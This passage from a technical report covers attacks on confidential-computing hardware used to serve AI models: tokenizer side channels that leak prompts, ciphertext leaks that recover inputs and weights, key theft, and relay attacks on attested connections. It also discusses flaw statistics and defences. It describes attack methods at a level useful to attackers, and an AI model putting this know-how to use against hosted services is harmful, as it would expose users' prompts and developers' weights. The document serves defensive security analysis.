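The trick works because NVIDIA's report identifies a GPU but doesn't tie it to a particular CVM, as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains. Normally the CVM provides that tie, because the customer's own software talks to the GPU directly. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report doesn't need a real CVM, because the attacker's program can pose as one and pass the customer's questions to a confidential GPU somewhere else. Asking that GPU to sign a fresh random number wouldn't help, since it would return a valid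 signature.

Both applications relied on dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. The experiment showed that a genuine GPU report provides little assurance when the CPU report accompanying it is false. It didn't break the GPU's encryption or read the memory of a GPU in confidential mode.

### Reading prompts from the tokenizer

A hostile host can also learn prompts from a correctly attested CVM without decrypting anything. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) demonstrated this on Intel TDX by watching the tokenizer.

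To find a token's number, the tokenizer searches a large table in memory. Each token's entry has its own place in memory and stays there until the program restarts, so a host that knows which entries the tokenizer visits, and in what order, can reconstruct the text. TDX lets the host temporarily block pages of a CVM's memory, which a provider needs to do for ordinary memory management. When the CVM touches a blocked page, the host learns which page it was. The host then measures the processor's cache to find out which 64-byte part of that page the CVM used.

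Before the attack, the host must find where each entry is by sending its own prompts to the service and watching the result. This took about six hours for Llama 3.2, whose vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. When Hornetz and colleagues measured the attack's accuracy, they assumed that this preparation had succeeded and observed each victim's prompt only once.

In another test, the researchers hid invented personal details in 500 longer prompts. They recovered the complete card number, expiry date and security code from 79.2% of the prompts to Llama and 93.6% of those to Gemma 3. Llama's tokenizer took an average of 62 milliseconds to process a test question while under observation, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

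The researchers ran small models on the CPU, in a CVM with a single processor core. Running a larger model on a confidential GPU would not in itself be safer, because the tokenizer would still run on the CPU. A service handling many prompts at once might be harder to track, and an attacker would lack the list of tokens if the developer kept the vocabulary secret. But most developers build on public models whose vocabularies anyone can download.

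According to Intel's notice about the attack, *TDXRay* (2026), software inside the TEE can prevent the leak by following Intel's programming advice. Hornetz and colleagues built such a defence, a table whose pattern of memory accesses is the same for every token. It made lookups 52 to 369 times slower, but each still took only microseconds, much less than running the model. *OTRO* (2026) explores the same approach. AI services can therefore fix this leak themselves, without waiting for a new processor.

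### Recovering inputs and weights from encrypted memory

Other experiments target the neural network's own calculations, which usually access the same memory addresses whatever the input. Watching the addresses therefore reveals little, but the encrypted contents at those addresses can still leak information.

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

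Suppose a layer produces −2, 3, −1 and 5. ReLU turns these into 0, 3, 0 and 5, and the program writes them one by one into memory that it has already filled with zeros. On a processor with deterministic encryption, the encrypted memory changes after the second and fourth writes but not after the first and third. A host that can read the encrypted memory learns which values were negative. A network repeats this step many times for each input, and the combined results give the host a rough outline of the input.

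In *CIPHERSTEAL*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a program to turn such outlines back into pictures. It recovered faces of people who were not in its training data, and chest X-rays showing diseases even when it had been trained only on healthy ones. Networks compiled into standalone programs leaked more than those running in PyTorch, a common AI framework, because the compilers' optimisations produced more of the repeated values that leak information.

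The same team had already attacked weights in *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They trained a program on the encrypted traces of many networks built for other tasks, so that it could generate weights for a substitute that does roughly the same job as the victim. They didn't try to recover each weight exactly. If the victim sorts inputs into two categories, the attacker needs to observe it only once.

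| Attack | Victim model | What the attacker recovered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDXRay | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | One-sentence prompts | 91.5% average similarity; 287 of 500 exact |
| TDXRay | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | One-sentence prompts | 94.2% average similarity; 316 of 500 exact |
| CipherSteal | MobileNet, a few million weights | Chest X-rays | Victim gave the same diagnosis for 78.1% (compiled) or 68.8% (PyTorch) |
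| HyperTheft | ResNet, sorting photographs into ten categories | Substitute weights | 68–73% accuracy, or 91–94% when 21 substitutes voted |
| HyperTheft | Vision Transformer, same task | Substitute weights for its attention layers | 78–85% accuracy, or 90–94% when 11 substitutes voted |

The original image models in the HyperTheft test were 90–95% accurate, so a group of substitutes came close to matching them. But sorting photographs into ten categories is a narrow task, and these results don't suggest that an attacker could rebuild a large language model this way. For every model except the Vision Transformer, both studies also simulated the traces on an ordinary computer, because the tool for recording them in detail didn't work with current SEV-SNP firmware. Yuan and colleagues report that simulated and real traces matched on the programs they could compare.

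In *Relocate-Vote*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to attacking language models by using encrypted memory to leak information about tokens from a model that skips calculations involving zeros. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) shows that a network's memory addresses can also reveal information. In many AI frameworks, functions that play the same role as ReLU access different addresses for different values, and the paper's attack uses this to recover hidden parameters from a TEE.

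These attacks apply to models running on the CPU. Large models keep their intermediate results on the GPU, whose protected memory the host can't read even in encrypted form. On the CPU, ciphertext hiding on AMD's Zen 5 processors and TDX's read restrictions also prevent host software from reading encrypted memory. For a large confidential service today, the tokenizer is a more practical target than the neural network's arithmetic.

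### Why one key can be worth a whole model

An attacker who wants a model's exact weights can steal the key that decrypts them, which is easier than reconstructing the weights. For example, a hypothetical model with 500 billion weights of two bytes each fills a one-terabyte file, which the developer encrypts with a 32-byte key. The host stores the encrypted file and can copy it at any time without breaking into anything, so an attacker who controls the host only needs to extract the key.

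Now suppose a flaw lets the host read one bit per second from the CVM. Reading the weights directly would take

8 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 250,000 years

but reading the key would take 256 seconds, a little over four minutes. After that the host can decrypt the whole file on another machine. A leak that looks too slow to threaten a terabyte of data is fast enough to steal it, provided that the attacker can find the key, as the Skyfall researchers did in a specially altered test CVM.

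Once an attacker has copied the model, a patch or a new key comes too late to protect it, as it does when a host has already read a disk key. The copy stays useful until a better model makes it obsolete.

### Stolen weights, exposed prompts and altered models

Stolen weights mainly harm the developer at first, since a competitor gets the result of an expensive training run for nothing. Others may be harmed later, because whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to drop its refusals. They can also study the model closely. Yuan and colleagues needed only approximate weights to improve attacks that reveal whether a particular record was in the training data.

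Leaked prompts harm users, and the damage depends on how long the flaw stays open. A host that exploits it for a month can read that month's prompts, but not those sent after a patch. Earlier conversations are also exposed if the service stored them where the host could decrypt them. Users can't take back a leaked diagnosis or business plan. But unlike a leaked weight file, which exposes the whole model, one leaked prompt doesn't automatically expose other users.

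An altered model may be the hardest of the three to notice. A host with write access to a CVM could change the instructions that go with each prompt, or replace the weights before they reach the GPU, so that the model gives bad advice on one subject and answers normally on everything else. Damage that reduces a model to guessing is easier to spot. Yuan and colleagues describe attacks that do this by flipping selected bits in memory. Choosing those bits normally requires knowledge of the weights, which their substitute models provided.

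The developer can repair an altered model by reloading the correct file, but cannot undo a theft. Someone has to discover the change first, though, and decisions people made on the altered model's advice may be hard to trace. The launch digest doesn't cover the weights, so the customer's software has to check their hash itself. Even then, a host that turns on debugging after the check could change the weights on their way to the GPU.

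Theft of the weights is probably the worst outcome for a developer with a valuable secret model, because it cannot be undone. A hospital using a freely available model has no secret weights to protect, so the privacy of the prompts and the accuracy of the answers matter far more.

### Diversion attacks on the connection

An attacker can mislead a user even if all the chips and firmware work as designed. The attestation report reaches the user over a network connection, and the user needs to know that the machine it describes is the one at the other end.

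An ordinary secure website proves its identity with a certificate. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two attested TLS protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard, that send attestation evidence in place of the certificate. The user's device learns that it has reached a genuine TEE with the right software, but not whose TEE it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to a different server, such as one in a building where the attacker has already installed an interposer.

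*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a relay attack, in which an attacker opens a connection to a genuine TEE, then reuses its attestation report in a separate connection to the user. The user checks a report from a genuine TEE but encrypts the prompt to the attacker, who can read it and pass it on.

Designers try to prevent this by binding the evidence to the connection, so that it is valid nowhere else. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Sardar's team tested seven such bindings and that none stopped relay attacks. *TEE Anchor* gives a more optimistic assessment of designs that bind the server's certificate and not just a random number. The difference may depend on what the attacker has already stolen. According to *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), attacks on some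 designs start from compromised credentials that a server reuses, and binding evidence to a server's key achieves little once the attacker has that key.

SC Media lists Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products. *Intra-handshake.fail* (Sardar, 2026) rates the severity of the associated vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, at 7.5 out of 10. The flaw is in the protocol, so a microcode patch wouldn't fix it, but a service could repair it without new processors. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation owning a machine vouch for it, which would rule out diversion to a stranger's server. Another approach is to attest after the TLS connection is established, which its designers expect to prevent relaying.

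Diverting connections also makes other flaws more useful to an attacker. An attacker who has compromised one machine can normally read only the prompts sent to it, but diversion can also bring it prompts meant for well-protected servers elsewhere.

### What the deployed services still trust

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. The attacks on AMD, Intel and NVIDIA firmware don't directly apply to it. But Apple designs the chips, writes their firmware and operates the service, so users depend on one company for all three. Apple publishes the server software for outsiders to inspect, and a user's device sends requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Someone reading the log still has to trust that the chip reports its software accurately.

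Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on AI chips that Google designed. Its users likewise trust Google as both chip designer and operator. Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests in WhatsApp, uses CVMs and GPUs in confidential mode. This divides trust among more companies, but a serious flaw in the processor or the GPU, or a diverted connection, could expose a message.

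AI laboratories' public efforts are less advanced. Hornetz and colleagues report that Anthropic has developed a trusted loader for running models in virtual machines, while OpenAI has proposed trusted hardware for advanced AI. Such a loader becomes part of the TCB, along with the processor's firmware. Microsoft's Azure rents out CVMs with H100 GPUs, so a customer can build a similar service but must trust Microsoft's physical security as well as the chipmakers.

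In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues warned Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about the tokenizer attack. They demonstrated it only on Intel TDX, so the six companies' services were not necessarily all vulnerable. Each company would have to check whether the host can observe the company's tokenizer, including on hardware the researchers didn't test.

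## How many flaws remain undiscovered?

Nobody has counted the flaws left in AMD's and Intel's TEEs, and there is no direct way to count them. Public lists contain only the flaws people have found in the places they looked, and they give little detail. When Shen and Qin searched AMD's old security bulletins for a way into the security processor, most entries lacked the technical information they needed. The flaw they chose had been in AMD's bulletins since 2021, but no outsider showed how to exploit it until their MilanLaunchy attack in 2026.

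Even the severity of a listed flaw can be hard to judge. In February 2026, AMD described CVE-2025-48509 as missing checks related to RMP initialisation, which might let a host administrator damage the integrity of a CVM's memory. AMD scored its severity at 1.8 out of 10. The public record for RMPocalypse, GCVE's *CVE-2025-0033* (2025), is about as short and also mentions a host administrator, RMP initialisation and a possible loss of integrity, yet RMPocalypse defeated all of SEV-SNP's guarantees. CVE-2025-48509 may well be minor, but a customer can't tell that from its entry.

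Flaws disclosed later give a minimum count for past dates. On 1 January 2025, a Zen 5 server with every available update had at least six flaws that could help a hostile host break into a CVM: EntrySign, StackWarp, RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus. Mior was probably a seventh, since it also worked on firmware from before the Fabricked fix. None of them was public at the time, and the server would have passed attestation. The number for today is very unlikely to be zero, but it will become known only over the next few years.

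### How long the known flaws lasted

The dates below come mainly from the researchers' papers and AMD's bulletins. The EntrySign timeline comes from Solar Designer, and the TDX timeline comes from Swidowski and colleagues.

| Flaw | Oldest affected product | Reported to the vendor | Fix released | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntrySign | Zen 1 (2017) | 25 September 2024 | 17 December 2024 | 3 February 2025 |
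| RMPocalypse | Zen 3 (2021) | 3 February 2025 | By October 2025 | October 2025 |
| StackWarp | Zen 1 (2017) | By June 2025 | June to December 2025 | 15 January 2026 |
| TDX migration flaw (CVE-2025-30513) | TDX Module 1.5 | Mid-2025 | September to December 2025 | 10 February 2026 |
| Fabricked | Zen 3 (2021) | August 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | April 2026 |
| BreakFAST | Zen 4 (2022) | September 2025 | — | May 2026 |
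| Staleus | Zen 4 (2022) | September 2025 | — | June 2026 |
| BadFuse | Zen 3 (2021) | 8 April 2026 | None | 2026 |
| Mior | Zen 5 (2024) | By August 2026 | SEV firmware on 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December | November 2026 |

The flaws whose origin can be dated were about two to eight years old when the vendor learned of them. EntrySign had been in AMD's processors for about seven years. The fault behind StackWarp was about eight years old, since CISPA traces it to Zen 1. The researchers who found Fabricked tested only a Zen 5 chip, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers, so the flaw was about four years old.

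RMPocalypse, Fabricked and BadFuse all affect the first generation of processors that supported SEV-SNP, and RMPocalypse and Fabricked also affect the next two generations. Newer servers can therefore have the same flaws as older ones, and a design that has been on sale for years may still have its original flaws.

These ages are a poor guide to how long an average flaw lasts. The table leaves out undiscovered flaws, which are still getting older. SEV-SNP is also only about five years old, so no flaw specific to it could have lasted longer.

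### How long customers were exposed after the vendor knew

The public learned of EntrySign 131 days after Google reported it. RMPocalypse, Fabricked and BreakFAST each took about eight months to go from report to public disclosure, and Staleus took about nine.

For part of that time there was no fix. AMD took 83 days to give customers such as server manufacturers a fix for EntrySign, and between three and four months for Fabricked. Once a fix exists, a careful operator can install it, but the users of that operator's CVMs don't yet know to insist on it. For StackWarp, this stage lasted 185 days, from AMD's release of the microcode patch on 14 July 2025 to its public bulletin on 15 January 2026.

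Publishing a flaw doesn't end the exposure either. AMD didn't add the version numbers to check in attestation reports to its StackWarp bulletin until 27 February, 43 days after first publishing it, according to the bulletin's revision history. Owners of Zen 5 machines had also had to wait, because AMD was late to add Zen 5 to its EntrySign bulletin.

A fix can also leak before the flaw is announced. On 21 January 2025, Tavis Ormandy, one of the five people who found EntrySign, wrote on a public mailing list that a motherboard maker seemed to have released the patch early. Another member asked whether an attacker could get around the fix by restoring an older version. Solar Designer quotes Ormandy as saying he wasn't sure, because he had never seen the patch before. Anyone who examined the patch could have begun studying the flaw almost two weeks before AMD announced it.

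A confidential VM can run for months, and Swidowski and colleagues point out that TDX doesn't notify it when the operator updates the underlying firmware or microcode. The customer therefore doesn't know when to ask for a new attestation report. A new report also can't show whether someone exploited a flaw before the update fixed it.

### Estimating the total from two reviews

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking the fish from one catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate how many flaws are in code that two teams have searched separately.

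Suppose the first team finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *m* flaws are on both lists. The second team found *m* of the first team's *a* flaws, a success rate of *m*/*a*. If it did equally well on all *N* flaws in the code, then *b* ≈ *N* × *m*/*a*, which gives

N ≈ ab/m

This formula doesn't work when the teams have no flaws in common, because it would divide by zero. A standard correction avoids the problem:

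N ≈ (a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

As an invented example, let one team find five flaws and the other six. If none are the same, the estimate is 6 × 7 − 1 = 41. The teams have found 11 flaws between them, so about 30 would remain. The result changes sharply with each shared flaw:

| Flaws found by both teams | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 41 | 30 |
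| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |

A single flaw found by both teams would halve the estimate of 41, which is also much less precise than it looks. If there were 41 flaws, all equally easy to find, two such teams would have no findings in common about 43% of the time. That probability would be about 97% with 1,000 flaws and about 4% with 15. A lack of overlap is therefore good evidence against a very small total, but it sets no upper limit.

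The method also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which is untrue of firmware. Suppose a program has 10 easy flaws and 90 very hard ones. Two teams each find eight of the easy ones, with six in common. The formula gives a total of about 11 flaws, but the program has 100.

The teams must also work independently. If both use the same tools or follow the same published research, they will find many of the same flaws and the estimate will be too low. If they divide the code between them, they will have few findings in common and the estimate will be too high.

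The numbers in the example match two real reviews. Microsoft and Intel found six vulnerabilities in TDX 1.5, and Google and Intel later found five. These results don't imply that TDX 1.5 had 41 vulnerabilities, because Intel fixed Microsoft's findings before Google began, so Google couldn't have found the same flaws again. The code had also changed, the teams concentrated on different parts of it, and Intel took part in both reviews.

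Google's search for Spectre gadgets overlapped with Intel's earlier fixes. Gemini flagged 14 exploitable gadgets, of which Intel had already fixed nine (64%). If those 14 were representative, Intel had missed about a third of all such gadgets in the module. They probably weren't, because Intel's usual fix adds a recognisable instruction to the code, and Swidowski and colleagues told Gemini to check for it. This may have made the fixed gadgets easier to notice, in which case Intel had missed more than a third. Estimating the total number of gadgets would also require knowing how many Intel had fixed but Gemini had missed.

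### How often separate teams find the same flaw

Studies of ordinary software suggest that two groups searching for flaws usually find different ones. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 flaws, most of them kept secret by a private group, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in browsers and Android, and estimated 15% to 20% a year.

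At those rates, the chance that someone else finds a particular flaw during an eight-month wait for publication is about 4% to 14%. Neither study covered processor firmware. Fewer people look for flaws in it, which should make rediscovery less likely, but they tend to follow the same few published leads, which should make it more likely.

If the rate of rediscovery is low, an attacker probably hasn't yet found any given flaw that researchers report. But if attackers have their own collections of flaws, most of those will be different from the ones researchers report, so the fixes won't affect them.

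### Why years of normal operation prove little

If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, the tests show with 95% confidence only that its chance of failure per test is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the chance is below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion tests without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found a similar limit for time in service. If the only evidence is that a system has run for a certain period without failing, there is about an even chance that it will run for the same period again. Five years without a failure in SEV-SNP would, by itself, support only about even odds of another five years without one.

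These calculations also assume that future inputs will resemble past ones, but attackers deliberately choose inputs that normal use would never produce. Reliability in daily use is therefore almost no evidence about flaws that only such inputs expose. For example, AMD's processors could have loaded genuine microcode patches indefinitely without revealing EntrySign, because the flaw only matters when someone builds a false patch with a matching hash.

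### Where researchers have looked

Most of the attacks in the table are on AMD, but this doesn't show that Intel's products have fewer flaws. The Fabricked researchers turned to AMD because of Intel's secrecy.

AMD's openness helped Schlüter and colleagues find the flaw. They knew that something locked the interconnect's settings during start-up, but not what. They report that a comment in openSIL, AMD's open-source start-up code, revealed that the security processor sets the lock. They then used the source code of coreboot, an independent open-source project, to find the commands that the UEFI sends to the security processor. In an undocumented design, they might have taken much longer to find a similar flaw, or given up.

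Researchers also tend to keep studying components where they have already found flaws. All five attacks that mislead AMD's security processor came from one university, whose researchers had learned how the chip's internal network behaves. XCA's *Mior* (2026), their own page on the latest attack, describes it as "yet again corrupting the routing". Their earlier work probably made each later flaw easier to find. The number of attacks partly reflects the effort they had put into studying the chip.

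A few years ago the same comparison would have made Intel look worse. Unmitigated Risk dates the first side-channel attacks on SGX to 2017 and Foreshadow to 2018, and lists three more classes of attack in 2019. SGX was the best-known TEE at the time, and researchers had plenty of machines to test.

TDX is immune to Staleus, and the StackWarp team found nothing when it searched one Intel chip. Both results are slight evidence in Intel's favour. The small number of published flaws in Arm CCA is even weaker evidence of its security, because researchers have had hardly any commercial hardware to examine. The same is true of the firmware in NVIDIA's GPUs, which is closed.

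### What AI does to the stock of flaws

In 2025, Google's search with Gemini took only days, including the human checking, and the models available at the end of 2026 are considerably more capable. Such searches are now cheap enough for a vendor to run before every release.

Searching for flaws with AI could reduce their number in the TDX Module, which is about 2 MB of source code, but only if Intel fixes flaws faster than new features introduce them. Swidowski and colleagues warn that the module grows with every feature. Outsiders can't run the same search on MCHECK, most microcode or the design of the silicon, because they don't have the source code. Progress there depends on whether and how thoroughly the vendors use AI themselves. AI can also speed up reverse engineering, so closed code may hinder attackers less than before.

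Anyone, including a hostile host operator, can download the TDX Module's source code and search it for flaws. An attacker needs only one usable flaw and can test each candidate privately on a rented or purchased server.

Fixes give attackers further clues. Intel began distributing fixes for the TDX Module in September 2025, five months before it announced the flaws. In those months, a hostile cloud provider could have looked for the flaws by comparing versions of the module, a method Google's reviewers used.

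Finding flaws faster also doesn't make them faster to repair. Each new TDX Module takes months to test, so if a model found a serious flaw every few weeks, the queue of repairs would grow. Operators already have a lot of work. Intel and AMD disclosed 200 or more vulnerabilities in November 2026, though it isn't clear how many of these AI had found. AMD can't properly repair a flaw such as BadFuse in chips it has sold, so finding it earlier only warns customers sooner.

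AI will probably help attackers of TEEs at least as much as defenders for the next few years, because searching for flaws takes days and patching them takes months. The balance should shift toward defenders for firmware that vendors can search thoroughly before release. It will probably shift last for older processors, because nobody can change their boot code or circuits.

### Has anyone used these flaws?

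Public statements by vendors and researchers report no real attacks. The GCVE record for RMPocalypse lists exploitation as "none", but its last update came less than five hours after it was published, too soon for anyone to have investigated.

The TDX flaw that made a CVM debuggable could not have been exploited on Google's machines, because it needed live migration, which Google says it had never enabled. Swidowski and colleagues add that Google keeps unalterable copies of past attestation reports. For the other four flaws, the team says only that it found no evidence of exploitation, and how much that shows depends on whether an attack would have left traces.

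Many of these attacks would leave little evidence. Reading memory doesn't alter it. A host that turns on debugging can restore the original control page afterwards, and a malicious microcode patch disappears when the machine loses power. Any remaining traces would be in the host's logs, which the customer can't see and a hostile operator could delete.

The value of finding no evidence can be put into numbers. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that an attack took place, and *d* the chance that someone would have noticed it. If nobody has noticed anything, the chance that an attack took place is

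p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

Suppose *p*, the prior chance that an attack has occurred, is 10%. The absence of reports lowers that chance to about 1% if people would notice 90% of attacks, but only to about 9.9% if they would notice 1%. These inputs are invented, but the second case is closer to the truth for attacks that a careful host can hide.

There are other reasons to think such attacks have been rare. Stealing an employee's password or exploiting a bug in the customer's own software is usually easier, and a cloud provider caught attacking its customers would lose a lot of business. These reasons apply less to intelligence agencies and to providers acting under secret government orders, which are also the attackers most likely to keep a flaw secret.

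## What limits the damage from an undiscovered flaw?

Version checks can't detect a flaw that nobody has reported, so protection against such a flaw can't depend on knowing where it is. Some measures make flaws rarer, and others limit what an attacker gains from one. A rough way to test each measure is to ask which published attacks it would have stopped.

### Smaller components and published source code

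Swidowski and colleagues found one flaw in TDX 1.5 that let a host take over a CVM completely. The flaw relied on live migration, so a TDX Module without that feature would not have had it. The researchers suggest that Intel let other organisations write versions of the module containing only the features they need. Customers would then have to trust a new author and check for a different module in the attestation report.

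Arm's monitor, the RMM, is designed to do less. *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li et al., 2022) explains that it leaves scheduling, memory allocation and device emulation to the untrusted hypervisor. For each command, the RMM checks the state of the memory involved, then performs one step or returns an error. Such short commands leave less room for the kind of mistake found in Intel's import command, which could stop halfway while another call changed the same CVM.

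Even a very small component can contain a serious error. EntrySign arose because one signature check used the wrong function, and BadFuse because a few fuses had no write lock. Published source code might have exposed EntrySign much sooner, since the secret key was an example from a public standard, but outsiders had to extract the key from a chip before they could recognise it.

AMD has released part of its SEV firmware source and its openSIL start-up code. Both releases helped researchers find flaws, but neither includes the microcode or the boot code in read-only memory. Two open projects go further and publish both circuit designs and boot code. OpenTitan, led by the non-profit lowRISC, does this for a complete security chip. Caliptra, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, does it for a block that chipmakers can build into larger processors to measure firmware and sign attestation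 reports.

On Milan, that layer contained the flaws behind MilanLaunchy and BadFuse. Only chipmakers can adopt such a block, and only in new chips. The block also wouldn't cover the firmware that sets up the RMP, where RMPocalypse and Fabricked succeeded. Customers get the full benefit of published firmware only if they can rebuild it and confirm that the result matches what the machine runs.

### What formal verification has proved

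Testing tries a limited number of inputs, while formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every input and every order of events that a model allows. The proof guarantees that the software meets its specification, but only if the hardware behaves as modeled.

Li and colleagues verified an early prototype of Arm's CCA firmware in two stages. They first proved that the C and assembly code matched a detailed specification, working through 43 layers of increasing abstraction. They then proved that the specified system protects data as well as an ideal machine that keeps each protected virtual machine's data in physically separate memory and releases information only through listed channels. A sceptical reader has to check only about 200 lines describing the ideal machine, because the proofs cover the much longer specification.

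The work exposed several bugs, including one that let the hypervisor create two data pages for the same address and swap them, so a virtual machine could see its memory change without having written to it. Another arose because Arm processors may reorder memory operations, so the firmware could treat a list as free for reuse before it had finished clearing it. Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault.

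In their proof, Li and colleagues assumed an attacker without physical access and excluded side channels, deliberately induced errors and attacks on the memory chips. No CCA processor existed yet, so they ran the firmware on Arm's software model of one. They also had to trust the compiler, because there was no verified C compiler for Arm.

Later work gave reasons for caution even about the parts the tools had checked. In *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) applied a second checking tool to the monitor and warned that a single tool can miss bugs. Arm's slides on the same work (2024) report 23 new violations, which are cases where the code failed a stated property but wasn't necessarily exploitable. Code also changes after a proof, and a proof about the 2022 prototype doesn't automatically cover the later implementation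 documented in Trusted Firmware's *Realm Management Monitor* (2026).

*VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) verifies a security module that runs inside an AMD CVM with more privileges than the guest operating system. The module accepts memory pages on the guest's behalf, measures software and stores keys. The paper proves that the module follows its specification, handles memory safely and doesn't leak secrets, even if a hostile hypervisor interrupts it and changes the hardware's state at any moment.

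The attempt to prove this revealed a flaw that AMD's own module shared. A hostile guest operating system and a hostile hypervisor could cooperate to steal the module's secret key:

1. The guest asks the module to share one of its pages with the hypervisor.
2. The hypervisor takes the physical page that holds the module's key and assigns it to the address of the shared page.
3. The guest asks for its page to become private again. The module accepts the page and gives the guest access, assuming that a page the guest had shared can't contain the module's secrets.

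Erasing the page after accepting it and before handing it over fixes the flaw. Zhou and colleagues reported it to AMD in May 2023, and AMD fixed its module.

VeriSMo caused almost no slowdown in its benchmarks. Most of the added effort went into verification, which needed about two lines of specification and proof for every line of working code. A 32-core machine can recheck the whole proof in about six minutes, but people have to update it when the code changes.

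Zhou and colleagues still trust the processor, their own model of it, the Rust compiler and the verification tool Verus. They ran VeriSMo on a third-generation EPYC server, and RMPocalypse later broke SEV-SNP on that generation. The proof remains valid, but it assumes the RMP works, and a host can rewrite the RMP on an unpatched machine.

Other researchers have verified models of AMD's design rather than the code itself. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (2024) covers attestation, key derivation and migration, and *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) is a later example. A model built from public documents will lack any behaviour that AMD hasn't documented, such as the coherence setting that Staleus exploited. The verification can also be wrong. *Cerisier* (2026) notes that researchers later found errors in the verification of VRASED,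 a TEE whose designers had checked both its hardware and its software.

Formal verification could probably have prevented the TDX import flaw and the missing ownership check that Dohrmann found, since both were errors in firmware logic. It would not have prevented CacheWarp, StackWarp or Skyfall unless AMD had also verified the circuits and microcode, which only AMD has the information to do.

Changing the programming language is an easier step. Intel wrote the TDX Module in C, which Swidowski and colleagues say is hard to verify formally. They recommend Rust, which would have prevented the arithmetic mistake in CVE-2025-32007 from causing a read past the end of the data. Rust wouldn't have prevented the import flaw, which was a logic error. A processor can also speculate past Rust's memory checks, as it can past checks in C.

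### Containing a breach

Some measures can limit the damage from a flaw before anyone finds it. Customers and operators can use several of them now, but others need new chips or the provider's cooperation.

| Measure | Known attacks it stops or limits | Main cost | Who can adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse migratable CVMs | The TDX import flaw | The provider must stop the CVM to repair the server | Customer |
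| Turn off hyperthreading | StackWarp | Each core runs one thread instead of two | Operator; the customer can check |
| Set strict minimum versions | Attacks on old firmware whose fix raised a version number | The customer's software rejects machines awaiting an update | Customer |
| Use keys that expire quickly | Use of stolen credentials after a repair | Frequent attestation; a failed renewal stops the service | Customer |
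| Derive attestation keys from measured firmware | The voltage attack and the first BadFuse method | Harder updates and no reporting of older versions | Chip designer |
| Require proof of location | Relaying to a machine outside the data centre | More trust in the provider | Provider and customer together |

The migration code stays on the machine even if a customer refuses migration for their CVM. To exploit CVE-2025-32007, a host creates its own migratable CVM and uses it to read the TDX Module's memory, whatever settings other customers chose. Swidowski and colleagues want switches that disable a feature for the whole machine, can't be changed after start-up and appear in attestation reports. Intel would have to make sure no call could reach the disabled code.

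Customers who need migration should apply their minimum versions to the destination as well, because a lax migration policy could let a CVM move from a patched server to a vulnerable one. TDX measures the policy and the migration helper but doesn't check whether either is safe, so customers have to review both.

Intel could also restrict which memory the TDX Module can access. Currently, a memory error or a Spectre gadget in the module may expose any private memory the module has mapped. Swidowski and colleagues propose limiting each memory access to a fixed window of addresses and keeping other customers' data and the migration keys outside it. A bug would then expose mostly the module's own records. They expect the address check to add almost no overhead on these processors, but say the total overhead needs more research.

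Giving credentials, such as database passwords, a short lifetime limits the damage after a flaw is fixed, but not while it is open. If each credential lasts one hour and the flaw stays open for 30 days, a hostile host can steal all 720 credentials issued in that time. The last stolen credential stops working within an hour of the operator installing the fix. Expiry does not protect model weights that the host has already copied.

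### The price of keys derived from firmware

With DICE, a chip derives its attestation key from a hash of its firmware, so malicious firmware couldn't obtain a genuine release's key by reporting a high version number. Shen and Qin point out that adopting DICE on AMD's processors would mean losing two conveniences.

If a new firmware release couldn't compute the old release's key, it couldn't report the older version to customers who haven't changed their rules. If a confidential VM had encrypted stored data under a key tied to the old firmware, someone would also have to re-encrypt the data before the update or keep a separate recovery key.

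The second is the freedom to publish several releases under one version number, which now lets AMD fix a minor fault without breaking customers' checks. Under DICE, even a one-line correction produces a new key, a new certificate and another entry on every customer's list of approved firmware. A provider with several server models would have to coordinate these changes for each firmware image.

### Proof that a machine stands in a known data centre

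Attestation identifies a processor and its software but not the building they are in. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence of location from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records which software a server started. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its own data centres.

In the stronger version, the customer rents a whole physical server:

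1. As the server starts, the processor measures the hypervisor and a software TPM, and stores the results in the physical TPM.
2. The software TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match an approved configuration.
3. The CVM includes a hash of that key's public half in its own attestation report.
4. The customer checks both reports, confirms that the key and the measurements agree, and follows the TPM's certificate back to the provider.

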